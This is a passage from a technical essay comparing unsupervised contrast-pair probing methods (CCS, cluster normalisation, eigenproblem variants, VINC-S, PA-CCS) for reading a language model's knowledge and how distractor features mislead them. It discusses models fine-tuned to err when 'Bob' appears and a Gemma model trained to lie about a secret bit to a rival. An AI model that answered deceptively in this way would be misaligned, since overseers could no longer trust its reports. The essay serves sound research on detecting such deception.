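Cluster normalisation can also fail because the clusters don't reflect the distractor. The toy model assumes that the activations contain both w and a·w. If a model represented only the product, the pair average would be zero on that coordinate, so the distractor would not affect the clusters. It could still be the most salient feature of the pair differences, which is what matters for CCS.

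The sentiment feature that Schouten and Bloem found on COPA might be like this. One answer in a pair often describes a nicer event than the other, so the feature takes opposite values in the two halves and largely cancels when averaged. But both answers also appear in the question, so the model could separately represent which one is nicer, and averaging would preserve this second feature. Without it, clustering couldn't group the pairs by which answer is nicer. Schouten and Bloem didn't try cluster normalisation on COPA, but it would be a good test because the distractor is natural and they have already identified it.

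Canavan and colleagues (2026) independently tested cluster normalisation with Llama 3.1 8B, on their maths problems that include a professor's opinion. It did not appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA over whole-dataset normalisation. They tested it only on this dataset and didn't investigate why it failed.

One possible reason is that this distractor is harder to find in the averages. In the earlier experiments, the two groups of questions differ by a fixed word, such as "banana" or "shed". The professor gives a different number for each question, so the two groups differ only in whether that number matches the first solution or the second. The clusters may therefore have followed something more obvious, such as the subject or length of the maths problem.

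If so, centring the pairs by the professor's actual choice should work better than centring them by the clusters HDBSCAN found. If that also failed, the problem would be the normalisation, not the clustering. For example, the professor's choice might affect the model's activations more on some problems than on others. The distractor would then vary within each group, and subtracting the group's mean would remove only part of it.

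I would give this failure more weight than a result from one dataset usually deserves, because real distractors are more likely to resemble the professor's opinion than a random word at the end of the text.

### A model's knowledge and a character's beliefs

Laurito and colleagues claim that their method reduces the effect of distracting features, but they explicitly don't claim that it can distinguish what a model knows from what a simulated character believes. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted roughly this outcome. They expected later unsupervised methods to avoid trivial distractors like "banana" and "shed" but remain vulnerable to simulated beliefs, which satisfy the same consistency conditions as knowledge.

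Removing Alice's stated opinion doesn't contradict this prediction. Her opinion was random with respect to the right answer, and it appeared as one of two words in the prompt. A realistic character's beliefs would mostly be correct. Laurito and colleagues mention in their introduction that distractors may correlate with the target, but the distractors they planted in these two experiments were random.

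Suppose a character is right about 90% of the questions, and write s for the character's answer. If the clusters don't follow s, a·s remains as an alternative to truth. If they do, centring removes a·s, but it also removes part of truth, because 90% of the right answers in one cluster are "Yes" and 90% in the other are "No". By the class-balance formula, truth keeps only 36% of its average size before rescaling. The more accurate the character is, the more of truth the method removes.

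To show the limits of their method, Laurito and colleagues also tried it on CommonClaim with the same plain, instructions-only and professor prompts as before.

Cluster normalisation made almost no difference. For Mistral-7B, it didn't change CRC-TPC's accuracy on any prompt, and it changed CCS's accuracy by at most one point, to 65%, 74% and 76%. The plain prompt was still the worst, so normalisation doesn't solve the problem of choosing a prompt.

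Laurito and colleagues conclude that there were no distractors to remove, and that the prompt instead changed the quality of the knowledge feature. This is doubtful, because the labelled probe did equally well with every prompt. Mistral-7B's own answers don't fit the explanation well either, since they were 72% accurate with the plain prompt but only 65% with the professor prompt, even though the professor prompt gave the better CCS probes. It seems at least as likely that the plain prompt made truth less salient than other features, and that those features didn't form clusters in the pair averages.

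## Do other contrast-pair methods avoid the spurious solutions?

Other contrast-pair methods mostly do not avoid the spurious solutions. The main alternatives to the CCS loss rule out the 0.5-everywhere solution by construction, and they exclude the constant labelling much as CCS does, by centring the two halves of the pairs. But none of them selects truth over a distractor that is equally consistent and more salient. Some do make the distractor easier to notice.

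### The midpoint-displacement loss

The simplest alternative is the loss that Fry and colleagues built to imitate CCS. Take a weight vector θ of length 1, and write u+ and u- for the projections of the two texts onto it. The midpoint-displacement (MD) loss is

MD loss = λ × mean of (u+ + u-)² − (1 − λ) × mean of (u+ − u-)²

The first mean is small when the midpoint of each pair is near zero, and the second is large when the two texts are far apart. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. There is no sigmoid or separate confidence term.

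Fixing the length of θ rules out zero weights, but a direction orthogonal to every training activation would still give 0.5 everywhere, with an MD loss of 0. If λ is below 1, any perfectly consistent direction that separates some of the pairs has a negative loss, so it beats the constant solution. At λ = 1 this advantage disappears, and the constant solution ties for the lowest loss.

At λ = 0, the method uses only the displacement term and is the same as CRC-TPC. Fry and colleagues searched for the λ that best matched CCS on four sets of activations and five datasets. The best λ was at least 0.9 in all 20 cases and usually about 0.98, which gives the midpoint term roughly 50 times the weight of the displacement term. With 600 training pairs and 1,024 entries per vector, there is a space of at least 425 dimensions in which every training midpoint has zero component. A λ of 0.98 therefore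 favours directions in or near that space, some of which are consistent only on the training set.

When Fry and colleagues instead used labels to choose the λ with the best training accuracy, the average test accuracy was 75.6%, against 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for PCA. Three of the 20 cases account for about four fifths of the gain over CCS. In all three, the search chose λ = 0, so the improvement came from switching to PCA. But on Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder, PCA scored 77% and CCS 94%. Choosing between PCA and CCS required labels, which they list as a limitation.

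In the toy model, the MD loss does not favour truth over the last-word distractor. Both have midpoints of zero, so for every λ below 1 the minimum is whichever of the two is more salient. CCS at least finds truth from some starting points.

### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem replace gradient descent with a matrix equation. Stack the centred activations of the "Yes" texts as the rows of a matrix X₊ and those of the "No" texts as the rows of X₋. Let C = X₊ + X₋, and let X contain the rows of both. The difference-based version, called DRC, solves

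(CᵀC − XᵀX) n = κ n

Each solution n is an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue κ is the amount of stretching. Multiplying out the matrix leaves X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊, so for an eigenvector of length 1

κ = 2 × sum over pairs of u+ u-

κ is most negative for the direction along which the two texts in a pair lie furthest on opposite sides of zero. A pair with projections of 2 and −1.6 adds −6.4 to κ, while a pair with projections of 0.01 and 0.01 adds only 0.0002. A direction that gives 0.5 everywhere has κ = 0, so the method doesn't choose it if any eigenvalue is negative. The result also doesn't depend on a random starting point.

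DRC is a special case of the MD loss. Since (u+ + u-)² − (u+ − u-)² = 4u+u-, the MD loss at λ = ½ is twice the mean of u+u-, so it has the same minimum as DRC.

The ratio-based version, RRC, solves CᵀC n = κ XᵀX n, where κ is the relative inconsistency described earlier, so high variance alone doesn't make a direction score well. But if there are fewer training texts than entries per vector, the earlier dimension count implies that a space of directions ties with a ratio of exactly zero. RRC then needs more data, or a first step that discards some directions.

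The table compares both versions with 30 runs of CCS on Llama-2-7b. SNLI and EntailmentBank, like RTE, test whether one text follows from another. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Dataset and token | CCS lowest / median / highest | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, answer | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Comparisons, full stop | 92 / 92 / 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 / 93 / 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
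| SNLI, answer | 49 / 86 / 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| RTE, answer | 46 / 50 / 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| COPA, answer | 51 / 55 / 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |

The eigenvectors match CCS where CCS is reliable. On the other datasets they fall between its worst and best runs, and on SNLI and EntailmentBank they score below its median. So the method removes the risk of an unlucky start, but it scores lower on some datasets (by 13 points for RRC on SNLI) and still does poorly on those where CCS usually fails.

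### A distractor nobody planted

Solving an eigenproblem gives a list of directions ordered by eigenvalue, which helped Schouten and Bloem work out what went wrong on COPA. They identified the sentiment feature by reading the examples with the largest projections onto the top direction. For "The smoke alarm went off", the projection was 3.06 for "I burnt my dinner" and −2.18 for "I lit a candle". For "The shirt shrunk", it was 1.69 for pouring bleach on the shirt and −2.16 for putting it in the dryer. The unpleasant answer had the positive projection in both cases, but it was the more plausible answer only in the first. When neither answer was especially pleasant or unpleasant, as when a mother picks up her crying baby or the baby crawls to her, both projections were close to zero.

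The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs, so the model did represent something close to the right answer. But the first direction in the list was sentiment, even though nobody had planted it.

This check is practical because reading examples required no labels. However, it required a human who could recognise the pattern, which would be harder for a feature humans have no name for. Showing that the second direction was the useful one did require labels.

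Checking the eigenvalues can reveal a problem before anyone reads an example. On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue is clearly larger in magnitude than the rest. On COPA the first two stand out, and on SNLI the values are more evenly spread. Schouten and Bloem found these flatter patterns on the datasets where CCS was less reliable, and they interpret them as a sign that the pairs don't isolate one feature.

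The opposite pattern, a single dominant eigenvalue, is less reassuring. In the toy model, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the features' scales. If a distractor is three times as salient as truth, its eigenvalue is nine times as large, and the pairs appear to have isolated a single feature. The warning works best when truth and the distractor are about equally salient, and it can fail when the distractor dominates.

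More elaborate pairs don't change this ordering. In their experiment on statements about cities, Schouten and Bloem formed all six pairs from four versions of each statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". Truth came first in the list, ahead of the XOR of truth with negation. The choice of pairs doesn't explain this, because truth, negation and their XOR each differ in exactly four of the six pairs. Truth presumably came first because it is the most salient of the three in Llama-2-7b.

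Canavan and colleagues tried to use a list of directions without inspecting it. They added up the scores of the first 128 or 256 principal components of the pair differences. One version reversed any component that disagreed with the running total on most questions. The other gave more weight to components that did well on an easy labelled dataset of number comparisons.

When the prompt asked whether the political statements were factually correct, these ensembles were the only methods whose answers did not follow political leaning more than correctness. Adding the easy labels to a single probe's CCS loss wasn't enough to achieve this. But on the news comments, the ensembles still followed the toxicity feature, so their success may depend on the dataset.

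### Invariance across paraphrases

Another option is to require more of truth than consistency under negation. EleutherAI did this in VINC-S, the follow-up to CCS whose erasure step came up earlier. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, and the method maximises a weighted sum of four quantities along a direction of length 1:

- the variance of the activations, after averaging over the paraphrases of each statement
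- minus the variance among paraphrases of the same statement
- the negative covariance between the two halves of the pairs, which rewards consistency under negation
- the separation between the average true and the average false statement, if some labels are available.

The solution is again the top eigenvector of a matrix. If the objective weights variance and negative covariance equally and has no other terms, the method becomes CRC-TPC applied to the averages.

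Paraphrase invariance alone would again allow the 0.5-everywhere solution, because a direction along which the activations don't vary is perfectly invariant and therefore optimal. The variance term prevents this, much as the confidence term does in CCS.

Paraphrases help against distractors that depend on the wording. Suppose each question has k paraphrases, and each paraphrase ends in "banana" or "shed" at random. Averaging over the paraphrases divides the distractor's variance by k, before the invariance term has any effect. With equal weights on the first three terms, the distractor's total score is proportional to 3/k − 1, which is negative for more than three paraphrases, while truth keeps its full positive score.

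However, if all paraphrases of a question end in the same word, that distractor is as invariant as truth and the extra term doesn't help. The same is true of sentiment, political leaning or the opinion of a named expert, since a good paraphrase preserves them. Paraphrasing is more promising for answer length, since paraphrases of different lengths could reduce that distractor. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) partly blame answer length for the poor results on command sequences.

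EleutherAI tested VINC-S on 12 tasks with models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contains "Alice". It trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested how well they ranked the answers to harder questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, VINC-S had an AUROC of 0.648 with its best settings, compared with 0.63 for the direction joining the average activations of true and false statements and 0.611 for CRC-TPC.

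These differences are small. All the best settings used variance and left out consistency under negation, since including it made the results worse when averaged over layers. EleutherAI thought paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". Variance turned out to be important, although the researchers had suspected it would be useless because there was no principled reason for it. This fits the ablation of CCS, in which most of the accuracy depended on the confidence term. The results call for some caution because the probes read activations at the answer token, while the fine-tuning had concerned the end of the prompt.

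### Testing a probe under reversed polarity

Polarity-Aware CCS (PA-CCS) trains probes the same way as CCS, so it allows the same spurious solutions. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* uses it to check a probe after training. Each safe statement is paired with a harmful one, often the same sentence with "not" added or removed. Each statement has a "Yes" and a "No" version, so the probe produces four probabilities per pair.

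The main check for present purposes is the contradiction index:

CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

The first measure is 0 if the probe fully accepts one statement and fully rejects the other. A second measure, polar consistency, compares how strongly the probe accepts a statement with how strongly it rejects the opposite statement. Polar consistency is close to its ideal value of zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it can't detect that solution by itself.

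Applying the index to some idealised probes shows which solutions it can catch:

| What the probe follows | Safe, Yes | Safe, No | Harmful, Yes | Harmful, No | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which statement is safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing (0.5 everywhere) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" to everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A last word that both statements share | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
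| Absence of "not", if the harmful statement contains it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The index detects the constant labelling and any distractor that is the same in both statements, such as their topic or a shared last word, but not a distractor that changes with the polarity. In the dataset built from negations, about half the harmful statements and half the safe ones contain "not". A probe that rejects every statement with "not" would have a perfect contradiction index but would separate harmful from safe statements with only about 53% accuracy. The index therefore needs to be reported with accuracy, which requires labels.

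The control in which "ttt" replaces "not" gives some evidence that the probes on the larger models didn't merely detect an inserted token, since such a probe should have been able to use "ttt" just as well. Removing the real negation changed these models' contradiction index by 0.322 on average, whereas rephrasing the statements changed it by only 0.073.

The index also mixes contradiction with low confidence. A probe with outputs of 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 orders every statement correctly but has an index of 0.42. Among the layers of larger models that separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, the median index was 0.41, near the 0.5 of an uninformative probe.

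### Would more consistency conditions help?

A method could impose conditions beyond negation and paraphrase, such as requiring that the probability of "A and B" never exceed that of A. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such additions won't isolate a model's knowledge, because any coherent set of beliefs satisfies these conditions. A powerful model that simulates other agents will represent their beliefs, which can satisfy the same conditions.

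Alice, who deliberately gives the wrong topic for every text about a company, is a simple example. Her answers are consistent under negation and don't change when somebody rephrases the text. If she judges compound statements from their parts, her answers to those are consistent too. Imposing all three conditions would therefore still not favor the right topics over hers.

More conditions could still rule out some candidate features. Many people contradict themselves when a question is reworded, so a paraphrase condition should weaken features that represent their beliefs. But features that represent the most coherent characters would remain, and these characters are also the hardest to tell apart from the model itself.

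Burns had already suggested listing every truth-like feature, on the assumption that there are only a few. The eigenproblems make listing easier. On COPA, two candidates stood out, and one was recognisably sentiment. This is mildly encouraging, but a character's beliefs would be harder to recognise than sentiment, because they would match the right answers on most questions humans can check.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue in their post that it matters whose beliefs a probe finds, even if we only want accurate ones. They say simulated characters may disagree about important predictions, and the available correct answers may be too limited to show which character is right. This seems like the strongest part of their case, because it doesn't depend on what it means for a model to have knowledge of its own.

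A commenter under the post went further and argued that a base model, trained only to predict text, has no knowledge of its own. In this view, everything in the model simulates human writers, and the nearest thing to knowledge would be an average of human opinion. Training a model to act as one consistent assistant might change this. If the commenter is right, experiments on base models such as Chinchilla can show whether a method finds right answers, but not whether it finds the model's own knowledge.

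Stricter conditions could even exclude the knowledge they are meant to find, if they require full coherence and the model's own beliefs are slightly inconsistent. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model's beliefs follow the laws of probability, because keeping a large set of beliefs coherent takes an enormous amount of computation.

All of this rests on argument rather than experiment. Canavan and colleagues, who ran the most recent tests, did not try conditions more sophisticated than those of CCS and the other methods they compared.

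### Two features with identical labels

A character who is right about every training question is harder still, because even labels can't separate the character's beliefs from the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an exact example using labelled probes. In a simple game, a language model has a secret bit, 0 or 1. It should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

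On the ally trials, the answer the game prescribes is always the true bit. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on these trials receive identical labels, so they are the same probe. On the rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to play the game, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, which means it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. A second probe, trained on both kinds of trial, scored 1.000, so the true bit was still readable. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the difference. The prompt also stated the bit explicitly, so the second probe may have read a stored copy of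 it.

Adding examples on which the two features differ is the remedy for a labelled probe, but it would not be enough for CCS. On a mixture of ally and rival trials, truth and the prescribed answer are different labellings, but both are perfectly consistent, so the loss would still not favour either one.
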